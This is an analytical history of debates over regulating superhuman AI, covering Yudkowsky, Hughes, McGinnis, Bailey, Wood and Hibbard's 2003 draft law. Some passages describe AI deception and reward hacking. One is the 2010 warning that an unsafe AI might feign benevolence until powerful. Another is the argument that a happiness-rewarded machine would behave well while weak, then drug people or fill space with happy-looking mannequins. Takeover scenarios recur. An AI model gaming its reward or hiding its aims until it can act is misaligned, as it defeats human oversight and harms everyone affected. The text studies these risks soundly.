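
Yudkowsky's position depended on who would lead AI development. He wrote that the existing force for safety was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to be able to handle Friendliness. For this to hold, talent had to matter more than money or luck, and people who were good at building AI also had to be good at making it safe and willing to make the effort.

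Yudkowsky knew that talent might not decide the race, and his model included the importance of talent relative to funding as a variable. He estimated that work on Friendliness should take at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would not gain much by skipping it. But if the rest takes ten years, a careful team may finish a year behind an equally good team that skips this work, which can be enough to lose a close race. The careful team might also want a "controlled ascent", holding back the AI's self-improvement while it checks the results. Yudkowsky advised keeping this stage short compared with the typical differences in speed between projects, so even a careful leader would have to hurry.

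The number of competitors matters too. He expected that, with enough computing power, crude methods such as directed evolution, which breeds programs by repeated selection, would work at least as well as deliberate design. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. The chance that every project is careful falls as the number of projects grows. If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *q* of being careful, the probability that all of them are is *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 99%, this is 90% for ten projects and 37% for a hundred.

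Yudkowsky himself later provided some of the best evidence against trusting able researchers. In a draft chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He imagined researchers who assemble an intelligent program from parts that happen to work. They don't deeply understand how the combination works, but they believe it will be friendly. Such people could be brilliant at building AI and would mean no harm.

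Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He reported that, as of 2007, AI researchers still didn't see Friendliness as part of their problem. He noted a few exceptions, including the field's standard textbook, which had a section on risks. He suspected that after decades of embarrassing promises, researchers had a taboo against discussing human-level AI at all.

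Yudkowsky also complained that neural networks were opaque even to their users. His "nightmare scenario" was a stock of mature, powerful techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, and their developers compete on money and computing power as well as talent. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted AI regulated by law, had criticised the institute in 2003 for leaving politics out of its plans.

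### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In the published chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) classified plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who must act | When it can work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough talent, will and money | One Friendly AI is enough to protect people | Build a Friendly AI first |
| Majoritarian | Most of a large group, such as a legislature or a profession | No single AI can do catastrophic damage | Slow a dangerous technology, or legislate for safe practice |
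| Unanimous | Everyone who could defect | Practically never | Halt or relinquish AI |

Yudkowsky saw more use for law here than he had in 2001. He thought that if well-behaved AIs could keep a badly behaved minority in check, legislation might require researchers to report publicly how they make their AIs Friendly, or penalise them when their AIs cause damage. The legislation would miss some cases, but humanity could survive them. Such laws also avoid his first objection to regulation, because they don't tell anyone how to design an AI.

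He did not expect to live in that world, though. He thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely and would produce a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses a key threshold. His example was *Homo sapiens*, which reached that threshold a little ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. A single defector could then defeat a majoritarian strategy, so somebody would have to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

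Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) found some of the chapter's claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but pointed out that the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. This saves part of the argument, but speed still matters to the case against government, because an AI that took ten years to build a decisive lead would give legislatures time to notice and respond.

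Yudkowsky also argued that it was safer to plan for the difficult case, in which AI advances in a sharp jump. If no jump came, the work on Friendly AI would still be useful and people could switch to a majoritarian strategy. A plan that assumed slow progress would fail catastrophically if there was a jump. But he thought majoritarian strategies take decades and enormous effort. Campaigners who waited to see whether AI developed slowly might start too late, so preparing for a jump can't entirely replace preparing for slow progress.

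If a halt must be unanimous, as Yudkowsky claimed, it is less likely to hold when more people are able to break it. If five governments each have a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is 95%. For a thousand independent laboratories with the same odds, it is practically zero. Yudkowsky expected the number of possible defectors to keep rising as hardware improved, and joked that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world fell by one point every eighteen months. In 2001 he had argued against slowing progress in computing relative to other technologies, but in the chapter he counted anything that increased computing power as a net negative.

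Yudkowsky still wanted to build the AI. In the conclusion to his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he wrote that he suspected humanity's practical alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

### The institute's 2010 paper

In 2001 Yudkowsky called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility", but by 2010 the institute was less dismissive of international agreements. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) responds to Joy's call for global restriction by pointing out that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, and that these benefits and AI's competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. This is a weaker objection than impossibility, and effort or better methods of inspection might make enforcement easier. MIRI later dropped the objection.

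Friendly AI remained the institute's main approach in 2010, but the paper also supports research on international cooperation and on ways to avoid an arms race. It warns that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win such a race, and cites Carl Shulman's work on arms control. This differs sharply from the view that the most advanced projects can be trusted to be the most careful. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, describes a broader change in the institute's mission between 2000 and 2012, from creating Friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

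Yudkowsky and colleagues also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just faster chips. In the 2001 model, hardware alone eventually brings AI within reach of a hacker. If AI also requires new insight, restricting research could delay it for longer than that model suggests. They still worried about a sudden takeoff, because by the time someone wrote the software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

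They also warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to do as it liked. Yudkowsky had said that a court would struggle to tell a Friendly AI from one that merely looked Friendly, and he preferred the informal judgement of sympathetic colleagues. But an AI that was pretending could deceive those colleagues too.

### McGinnis's version for lawyers

The same year, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, brought the argument into a law review with the essay *Accelerating AI*. He cites *Creating Friendly AI* repeatedly and agrees that relinquishment is futile, but mainly for military reasons. American forces had ten Predator drones in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and he thought no major power would give up the computing behind such weapons. He argued that if the United States did so alone, rogue states would have more reason to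 develop it.

McGinnis argued that an AI treaty would be even harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure while AI research "can be done in a garage". Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous work. McGinnis thought many would refuse, and that even willing scientists couldn't predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI. His point about garages was reasonable in 2010, but training the most capable systems now takes large data centres, which are harder to hide. A researcher can still work out a better method with much less computing power.

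Unlike the institute, McGinnis called for public funding. He accepted that the government didn't know enough to write requirements for a Friendly AI, or even to define one well enough to offer a prize. He instead proposed research grants modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

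Yudkowsky had distrusted committees of scientists, but these committees would only choose what to fund and could not force their theory on anyone else. The harder problem is that such grants would speed up AI along with the safeguards. McGinnis was comfortable with that partly because he thought programmers could fairly easily cure an AI's indifference to people by making it take human values into account. The institute considered this the hard part, and in their paper Yudkowsky and colleagues described human values as extremely complicated and largely hidden from introspection. They suggested that an AI might have to learn them by studying people.

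## The case for democratic regulation in the World Transhumanist Association

James Hughes agreed with Bill Joy that engineered germs, self-copying machines and self-willed AI might kill everyone. He also agreed with Max More that governments would never give these technologies up. He concluded that the world needed an international regulator with real powers. He argued for one while he was an officer of the WTA, which called for much less in its documents.

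### Why transhumanists should accept regulation

In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) told the left that a technology is not to blame for the power relations around it, and that progressives who tried to suppress technology altogether would lose public support. He told libertarian transhumanists that they needed a strong democratic state.

Hughes's first reason was safety. Libertarians hoped that liability and insurance would make companies careful, but Hughes thought this couldn't work for the largest accidents. "What insurance policy covers accidental destruction of the biosphere?" he asked. Insurers need a record of losses to set a price, and such an accident might leave no one alive to make a claim. He thought only a government could impose enough precautions in advance. Hughes claimed that such worries had already led More to endorse preventive government policies. If so,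 More's views changed only a little, since in 2023 he was still relying on liability law, contracts and insurance.

The other main reason was political. Hughes saw American technology policy as a contest between public hysteria and corporate greed, which left voters to choose between a free market and a ban. He thought "skittish publics" would give up on bans only if the state had believable and effective policies to prevent harm. He argued that transhumanists who denied that regulation was legitimate would "cede the field to the Luddites". For example, he thought frauds and medical disasters could set back public acceptance of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. He therefore wanted proof that human enhancements were safe before anyone used them, but didn't want "vague Luddite anxieties" to hold them up. This puts the burden of proof on the producer,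 whereas the proactionary principle puts it on whoever wants the restriction.

The safety argument and the political argument can support different rules. An inspection system might calm the public while checking the wrong things, and a rule that reduces a risk may frighten people by drawing attention to it. A company that cares only about avoiding a ban has a reason to support rules that calm the public, whether or not they reduce risk. Hughes wanted regulation to be both believable and effective, but only the safety argument requires it to be effective. The political argument also depends on a forecast of public opinion, and his essay gives no example of moderate regulation preventing a ban.

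Hughes's other reasons concerned fairness more than safety. He expected AI and nanotechnology to put many people out of work, and warned that the unemployed might smash machines unless governments offered retraining, a shorter working week and a guaranteed income. He wanted national health insurance to cover enhancement. He also thought it odd for transhumanists to follow Hayek in trusting an unplanned market, when their whole aim was to replace chance with design. A libertarian could answer that people may plan their own bodies without anyone planning society. Hughes had a stronger argument that markets themselves need laws, courts and police. He wrote that "Political convictions are largely a matter of faith," and admitted that comparing real states with imaginary perfect markets settles very little.

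### The plan for global regulation

Five years later, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007) set out what the regulator would do. Hughes began by taking even very unlikely catastrophes seriously. He recounted that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton suggested it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. For the eight billion people alive now, that risk amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Hughes asked whether three in a million was the right limit but didn't propose another.

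He argued against Joy that a complete ban had never been politically feasible for technologies that also had valuable peaceful uses. A ban would stop research on defences, and some countries would cheat. The Soviet Union and several other states secretly expanded their germ-weapons programmes after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Giving up the new technologies would also leave people exposed to epidemics, asteroids and ageing, so over several decades it might be more dangerous than continuing to develop them.

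Hughes thought self-regulation by scientists, companies or single countries was a welcome first step that could buy time, but not an adequate response. One problem was that preventing a hypothetical apocalypse is a poor investment. In 2004 the American government started Bioshield, a multibillion-dollar programme to buy vaccines and treatments for biological weapons, and drug companies still did not find the business profitable enough. Hughes answered the objection that regulation would stifle invention by arguing that most twentieth-century innovation came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories that were already regulated.

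Hughes's main model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which monitors the safety of civilian nuclear power and investigates states that may be using it as cover for weapons. He acknowledged that such arrangements had worked badly. The United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their own arms treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration withdrew from talks on adding them. (Hughes wrongly writes that it left the convention itself.) The international food-safety code was voluntary, and its committees heard far more from companies than from public-health groups.

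He found a more encouraging precedent in intellectual property, where states already have to stop domestic firms from violating foreign patents and copyrights or face sanctions. But powerful companies wanted that system because it protected their income, whereas AI regulation would subject them to inspection.

Hughes wanted new agencies that could carry out surveillance within countries and across borders. Violations would bring enforcement ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Intelligence services would monitor scientific publications for dangerous lines of research, and some papers would need official review before publication. A targeted tax on the firms that profited from risky technologies would fund research into safe design and defences. The details of his plans differed considerably for each of the three technologies.

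| Technology | How to detect danger | How to design for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | A global network to identify outbreaks; registered and traceable DNA synthesisers | Sterile engineered seed; synthesisers that refuse to make dangerous germs |
| Nanotechnology | Satellites that look for the heat of runaway machines | Machines that need special materials to copy themselves; tamper-proof software in nanofactories |
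| AI | Anti-virus groups, police and cyberwarfare agencies watching for self-willed software | Constraints and failsafes, of uncertain reliability |

He called AI the most speculative of the three threats, and he pictured it differently from the Singularity Institute. He thought a mind might emerge by accident, because he believed all the information technology connected to the Internet was by then about as complex as a human brain. He therefore considered the idea of an AI "facility" irrelevant and thought surveillance would have to cover the whole global information infrastructure. He did not describe a licence, a limit on system size or a statute specifically for AI, whereas the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already drafted a law.

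Companies built today's most capable systems on purpose, in large data centres, so Hughes was wrong about where to look. His alarm would also detect dangerous software only once it was running. That might be soon enough in a soft takeoff, when an early system could misbehave, be defeated and leave evidence, but it would probably be too late in a hard takeoff.

Hughes was closer to Yudkowsky on AI design than his support for legislation might suggest. Yudkowsky had feared that legislators would write something like Asimov's robot laws into statute. Hughes thought that fixed moral rules would work about as well on a learning machine as moral education does on people, but he still hoped for failsafes that would operate if a system began to act on its own will.

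Hughes's objection to Joy's ban also counts against his own plan. He named two main obstacles to global control. States did not want to lose the benefits of the technologies, and neither states nor firms wanted to open their laboratories to inspectors. Regulation reduces the first obstacle because the benefits continue. It does not reduce the second, and Hughes expected the monitoring of AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology to be even more invasive than nuclear inspection. If governments accepted surveillance good enough to find any dangerous AI, they could also use it to enforce a ban. His case for regulation over relinquishment therefore depends less on what inspectors can do than on how much people would lose by giving up the technology.

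He recognised that his plan might sound as quixotic as Joy's. He answered that political certainties such as the Cold War had collapsed in the past, and that governments had to create the agencies before a catastrophe because they might have no chance afterwards.

### What the association itself adopted

Hughes reprinted the first Transhumanist Declaration, which several dozen people began drafting in 1998. Its fifth point says it would be tragic if intelligent life went extinct, or if benefits failed to arrive because of "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". The word "unnecessary" implies that some prohibitions may be necessary, but the Declaration doesn't say which. It treats AI mainly as something whose limits technology might remove and whose welfare matters. The last point extends moral concern to "artificial intellects" and states that transhumanism supports no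 particular party, politician or platform. In March 2009 the organisation adopted a revised Declaration that made reducing existential risks an urgent priority and called for heavy funding, but again didn't propose a regulator.

The association also adopted the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a long list of questions and answers, in 2001. Close to a hundred people contributed, including More and Yudkowsky. The 1999 text expressed hope for a peaceful world order in which irresponsible or military use of dangerous technology would be less likely. It also expressed hope for stable democratic constitutions and the rule of law "on the international plane as well as the national", partly so that humans and posthumans could live together safely. The passage on international law remained in version 2.1, which the association published under the name of Bostrom (2003).

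The FAQ warned that the rich might buy greater intelligence first and then use it to become even richer. It advised societies that found this unacceptable to redistribute wealth or provide free services rather than ban the technology. That position is compatible with Hughes's social democracy, but also with leaving AI development entirely unregulated.

According to Hughes, the FAQ discussed a responsibility to shape public policy to prevent catastrophes. Neither his account of its politics nor the Declaration mentions an AI law, agency or treaty. The surveillance network, the tax and the sanctions were his own proposals, and he signed the 2007 chapter as an academic at Trinity College in Connecticut. The proposals are evidence of what a leading officer of the WTA believed, but they don't show that its members had agreed to them. More's libertarian friends could sign the Declaration without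 accepting any of them.

### Ronald Bailey's reply for the libertarians

Hughes extended his argument in the 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, which the science journalist Ronald Bailey reviewed in "Trans-Human Expressway" for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Bailey thought the book's history of transhumanism was good but its politics were wrong. The passages he quotes show that Hughes already wanted a United Nations with the power to tax nations and corporations, a standing international army, and agencies able to control "the health and environmental risks from new technologies".

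Bailey objected that Hughes had made a fetish of democratic decisions. He counted birth, death and enhancement among the questions about the ultimate meaning of life that the Enlightenment had taken out of politics. Since people don't get to vote on whom their neighbours sleep with, he saw no reason why they should vote on which embryos their neighbours choose. He pointed out that elected representatives, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans. He wrote that Hughes trusted majorities too much and hardly considered how wealth is created.

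This argument is strong when applied to embryos but weak when applied to superhuman AI. People who take an intelligence drug mostly risk their own health, but anyone who builds an AI they can't control puts everybody at risk. A libertarian may still doubt that a government would handle the danger well, but that is a separate objection and needs evidence about governments.

Bailey said that the social democracies Hughes admired, including Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, had outlawed the genetic and embryo research that transhumanists wanted. This was too sweeping. Germany did ban the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, but Britain had licensed embryo research since 1990, and in 2004 its regulator approved an experiment in therapeutic cloning, which produces cloned embryos for research. The British case fits Hughes's political argument fairly well, because a trusted regulator allowed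 work that other countries prohibited, while the German case fits Bailey's. The two cases suggest that a democratic regulator may permit or forbid a frightening technology, depending on factors that neither man explained.

Hughes had anticipated part of this complaint in 2002. He wanted an agency that would insist on safety but would not block a technology "for Luddite reasons", and he thought transhumanists who stayed out of politics made bans more likely. So he could treat the German law as a reason for transhumanists to take part in politics. But he had no way to stop a majority from voting for a ban. He had also described European governments as able to resist vocal extremists, which Bailey's examples make doubtful.

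The two also disagreed about whether regulation should be global or national. Bailey pointed out that the UN had just voted for an ambiguous resolution against human cloning, and warned that transhumanists might not like its next decision. A global regulator's mistakes apply everywhere, while under national rules a researcher can move to a more permissive country. That option is valuable to someone seeking a cure, but Hughes thought it made national rules inadequate, because a dangerous AI or germ would not stay in the country its makers had moved to.

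Hughes conceded a good deal where safety wasn't at stake. He preferred unequal progress to none, and Reason quotes him as accepting that enhancements for the rich are "probably still good for the rest of us in the long term", because early buyers make the technology cheaper and better.

### Fatalism about the Singularity

Hughes also argued with transhumanists who thought politics did not matter. Extropians polled in early 2002 expected, on average, that the next breakthrough to radically reshape humanity's future would come in 2017. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the Extropy Institute's board, had said that the social effects of superior robots were largely irrelevant, because people would fall away like the second stage of a rocket. Hughes called this sort of Singularity a "techno-Rapture" for people who felt relatively powerless.

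Hughes developed the comparison in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of the 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Millennialism is the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one after its destruction. Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until a higher power intervenes. They generally believe that people can't change the date or the outcome, so the best a believer can do is save souls in the meantime. Post-millennialists believe that people must accomplish certain things before the good world can arrive. Hughes also found the premillennialist pattern in secular movements. In classical Marxism, for example, capitalism destroys itself, and revolutionaries only explain to the workers what is happening.

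Many Singularitarians seemed to Hughes to treat technological progress the same way, as something no war, ban or shortage could stop. He put the Singularity Institute in a separate, "messianic" category. Its members believed in human action, but only by a few programmers who would build a machine to protect everyone else. Hughes called this magical thinking. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a Mormon blog post, lists the errors he wanted people to avoid: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism.

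A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, and Hughes himself had written that belief in the Singularity was unique among millenarian movements in having a rational, scientific argument behind it. The institute relied on a small team because it expected a hard takeoff that would leave legislatures no time to act. To refute that, Hughes needed to show that takeoff would probably be slow. His comparison works better as a warning about bias, because people who expect a machine to rescue them may neglect ordinary precautions that would be useful in either case. He also did not want to give up millennial hope entirely, because he credited it with building the political left.

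### David Wood's turn to a pause

By 2007, 16% of respondents to a WTA survey called themselves technoprogressive, the name that replaced "democratic transhumanism" on the movement's left. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies became the main organisation for technoprogressive intellectuals. It argued with libertarians over public research money, safety rules and equal access to enhancement, and with Singularitarians over whether public policy could do anything about catastrophic risks.

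David Wood, who argued with More in 2023 about how to add up the risks, shows how far this position has since moved. He calls himself a singularitarian on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he says he expects AGI to be possible within a few decades, very hard to control once it starts to emerge, and capable of either wonderful or terrible results. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to bring better ethics, since clever people are often no kinder than others. Wood thinks the outcome depends on what governments do beforehand.

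He used to share Hughes's doubts about bans. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* describes severe difficulties with any blanket ban on research that could lead to AGI. Nobody knew which improvement to an existing system would turn it into AGI, and it seemed extremely unlikely that every project that might do so would stop.

By August 2025 Wood had changed his priority from governing AGI as it arrives to pausing development of any new kind of AI that could lead to self-improving AI. He wanted the pause to last until there was good reason to be highly confident that a later AGI would be beneficial. On his blog, whose posts that year included *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), he put the chance of a pause at roughly two in three. One commenter estimated it at one in a hundred, and another called a pause impossible.

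Wood replied that governments in China and the United States had already made powerful companies obey them, and that small laboratories were less likely to have enough computing power to reach a breakthrough first. He cited the 1980s as a precedent, when fear of nuclear winter helped change attitudes among American and Soviet leaders. He wants governments to make the danger clear to the public and then apply controls where AI production is most concentrated, such as large clusters of chips and the few companies that supply unique services to chipmakers. Independent auditors would check compliance, and systems would have tamper-proof remote shutdown controls. He would start with simpler agreements among fewer countries and strengthen them as support grew.

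Much of this is the inspection system that Hughes wanted for regulation, but Wood would use it to enforce a pause. His pause is milder than Joy's relinquishment because it is temporary and allows AI modestly more capable than today's, which he thinks could produce abundance for everyone if people used it wisely. But it needs a legal line between better AI and AGI. When a dw2 reader asked where that line was, Wood answered that hard problems are not hopeless and pointed to another group's proposal.

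Before the UN General Assembly met in September 2025, he also urged national delegates to ask for AGI safety as a named topic in the annual debate. Every country would then have to state a position, and would need to consult its own experts to avoid looking uninformed. Some might call for a pause if it looked impossible to set up national licensing and international governance in time. Ben Goertzel, who opposed the 2023 pause, supports part of this programme. In a foreword to a book on AGI governance that Wood reviewed, Goertzel called for worldwide participation in shaping AGI.

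In a set of bullet points from December 2025, Wood returns to Hughes's worry about inequality. He argues that even an AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly could leave most people with no economic value and dependent on the goodwill of a few oligarchs. Even owners who weren't bad people might reasonably fear attack or displacement by one another, and so put their own security ahead of sharing the wealth. Wood wants governments to act before AGI arrives, because people whose work nobody needs will have very little to bargain with.

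## The 2003 argument over a draft law for AI

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, drafted a short law for superhuman AI because Yudkowsky had challenged him to. They had been arguing for most of the month on SL4 and AGI, two mailing lists for people who expected superhuman AI, some of whom hoped to build it. Hibbard wrote software that animates weather data and had published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. By his account, most SL4 members wanted AI left unregulated.

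### Who would own the most powerful AIs

The argument began on 9 May with Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which disputed the claim in *Creating Friendly AI* that the brightest researchers would lead the field and handle safety best. Hibbard thought it hardly mattered who had the ideas, because they would reach organisations that could afford a $5 billion computer. Researchers would publish their breakthroughs, sell them or produce them for an employer, and governments might seize some, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on those organisations' computers rather than on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Their owners would decide what the AIs valued, which would be profit for a company and political or military power for a government.

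He thought the most dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. In his view, only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could make the owners build AIs that protected everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments already did for cars and household chemicals.

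Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them. A rich organisation could define them to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines. This helps explain why his own law named such a concrete goal.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that someone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values could give it values that fairly represented the whole species. He found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for anything "so small and mean" as making an owner richer. People with less understanding would fail, and their AI would do something they never intended. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people build an AI by brute force without knowing what they were doing.

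This argument works only if the person who understands the AI also decides what it is for. Hibbard's point was that in a company those are usually different people, so even a high-minded researcher may work for an employer who chooses the AI's purpose. Yudkowsky could answer only for himself, writing that his institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price. If he was right that greedy owners would cause a fatal accident, the public had even more reason to stop them.

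### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics came from a mistaken picture of AI. He listed six assumptions that he believed the case for regulation depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard went through the list on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky rejected | What it concerns | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is a powerful tool that serves its users' short-term goals, like any other technology | Control | He never said "short-term"; intelligence includes foreseeing long-term effects |
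| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI | Takeoff | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get the essential ones |
| No AI improves itself rapidly or arrives decisively first, and AIs enter society a bit at a time | Takeoff | He didn't recognise this as his view |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because giving it a morality is an easy problem | Control | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
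| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Politics, though the answer depends on control | People expect officials to do this for nuclear power, and it need not be simple |
| Officials can understand design choices on which developers and the public have conflicting interests, and settling the conflict is worth more than the developers' greater competence | Politics | An AI built for profit or for military victory could do great harm to everyone else |

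The list was partly unfair because Hibbard's case didn't require AI to be a short-sighted tool or safety to be easy, though it did require time. On 23 May Ben Goertzel suggested that the two sides disagreed mainly about takeoff speed. He himself forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

Hibbard answered on 26 May that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the Singularity would follow years or decades after that. People take decades to learn good judgement, and he expected that a superhuman machine might learn faster but would have more to learn. He therefore believed in something close to the gradual arrival he had disowned two weeks earlier. He also accepted that regulation would come too late to matter if everything happened too fast for governments to act.

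Yudkowsky, for his part, wrote that he worried about AIs capable of rapid self-improvement. He conceded that if a powerful organisation owned a program with large social effects but no such ability, he might dismiss the problem as ordinary politics. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears if takeoff is slow enough.

The assumption about inspection matters at any speed, though. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power was weak here, because a reactor inspector can rely on well-understood physics. Yudkowsky said that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. An inspector would presumably have even more trouble. But Hibbard put the burden of proof on the designer, so an official who couldn't tell whether a design was safe could still refuse to allow it.

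### One sentence of law

By this point Hibbard had set out three possible policies. He thought a ban on AI, which Bill Joy wanted, was technically impossible and unlikely to be attempted for political reasons. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible too, because voters would be frightened by machines becoming intelligent and would insist on regulating them, as they would nuclear power. He therefore favored regulation as "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives". He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1 but offered no calculation.

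He did not want rules immediately. He thought regulation would be counterproductive while AI research consisted of scattered experiments, and he expected no political pressure for rules until a machine showed real intelligence.

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no previous advocate of AI regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation had to be one that Hibbard believed would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. This was a lower bar than in 2001, when Yudkowsky complained that no law a court could verify would *guarantee* a Friendly AI.

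Hibbard replied on 29 May. He warned that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. The one-sentence law required any machine that learns and can perform *N* or more operations a second to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value.

A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to get more of some reward, so the law fixes the reward it starts with. Hibbard defined "learning" broadly, as any change over time in how a system responds to its inputs. He defined "human happiness" as the output of another program, trained by experts in human behaviour to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

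*N* had to be high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated and low enough to rule out intelligence much greater than a human's. He guessed 10¹⁵ operations per second, or a million billion, based on various experts' opinions. Weather models, which he knew well, mostly don't learn, so they would have been exempt at any speed. Someone with a harmless learning program that needed more than *N* could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used it. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

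### The happiness signal

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the law would lead to everyone's death. He argued that a machine rewarded for seeing signs of happiness could get them by drugging people with what he called "euphoride", or by filling space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that looked happy. It would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing people would be the best way to get its reward, and would turn against them once it was sure of winning.

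Two weeks earlier Durant Schoon, another subscriber, had raised the drug problem, imagining an invasion of microscopic "bliss-bots". Hibbard had told him that drugs bring only short-term happiness and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He gave Yudkowsky much the same answer. He argued that a baby loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and that as its mind develops it connects these things to a rich understanding of who she is. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that this had never led him to consider giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

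Hibbard's example assumes what he needed to show. He cares about his wife and listens to her voice to learn how she is, whereas his proposed machine would act to raise the recogniser's score. Its model of the world might correctly include the fact that mannequins have no feelings, but that fact would affect its behaviour only if the score depended on it. If the score were the number of happy faces recognised, a quintillion mannequins would outweigh the roughly six billion people alive in 2003 by more than 160 million to one.

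Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's argument would defeat any definition of a goal in terms of things a machine can observe. That may well be true, and it was a fair complaint against Yudkowsky's institute, which had not yet defined its own goal, but it doesn't make Hibbard's definition safe.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in June 2006, after Yudkowsky used Hibbard's idea as an example of failure in a draft of his chapter on AI risk. The draft replaced the mannequins with a galaxy tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, so such pictures could not fool it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would be fooling it, and that the outcome looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. He argued that the machine can't make molecular smiley faces at first, so its trainers never get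 to mark them as wrong. By the time it can, the trainers' "frantic frowns" count for very little against the number of smiles.

Hibbard also said that he had changed his position in a 2004 paper, which proposed that the machine keep learning what counts as a human and as happiness, with reinforcement from the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The revision is an improvement because it lets people correct the machine, but the machine's own judgement determines who counts as a person, so if it started classifying mannequins as people, it would count their agreement too.

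By 2008 Hibbard described the goal as the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) explained that the magazine column, his first account of the idea, had mainly been about the political problem and had described the technical solution only informally.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had predicted that legislators would write into law whichever safe design sounded most plausible to them. Hibbard was not a legislator, but his draft did this. By Yudkowsky's standards it was also worse than useless, because the word "only" would have outlawed every other goal for a powerful learning machine, including Friendliness. Yudkowsky remarked that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence.

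Hibbard chose such a crude goal because officials could verify it. An inspector could check that a program's reward came from an approved recogniser of smiles and voices, but nobody knew how to inspect a program for benevolence. The goal turned out to be a poor substitute for what Hibbard wanted.

### The enforcement scheme

Without the happiness rule, the draft law would still provide a system for finding and controlling large AI projects. That system could enforce a different safety standard, or simply ban learning machines above a certain size. Hibbard described a strict version and a less strict one, and thought either would be necessary only until the Singularity, when safe AIs could take over the job.

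Under the strict version, only a government project could develop non-exempt learning machines above *N*. His model was the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Contractors could take part, and several designs could compete within the project. Its huge budget would attract talented designers who might otherwise join an illegal project. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.

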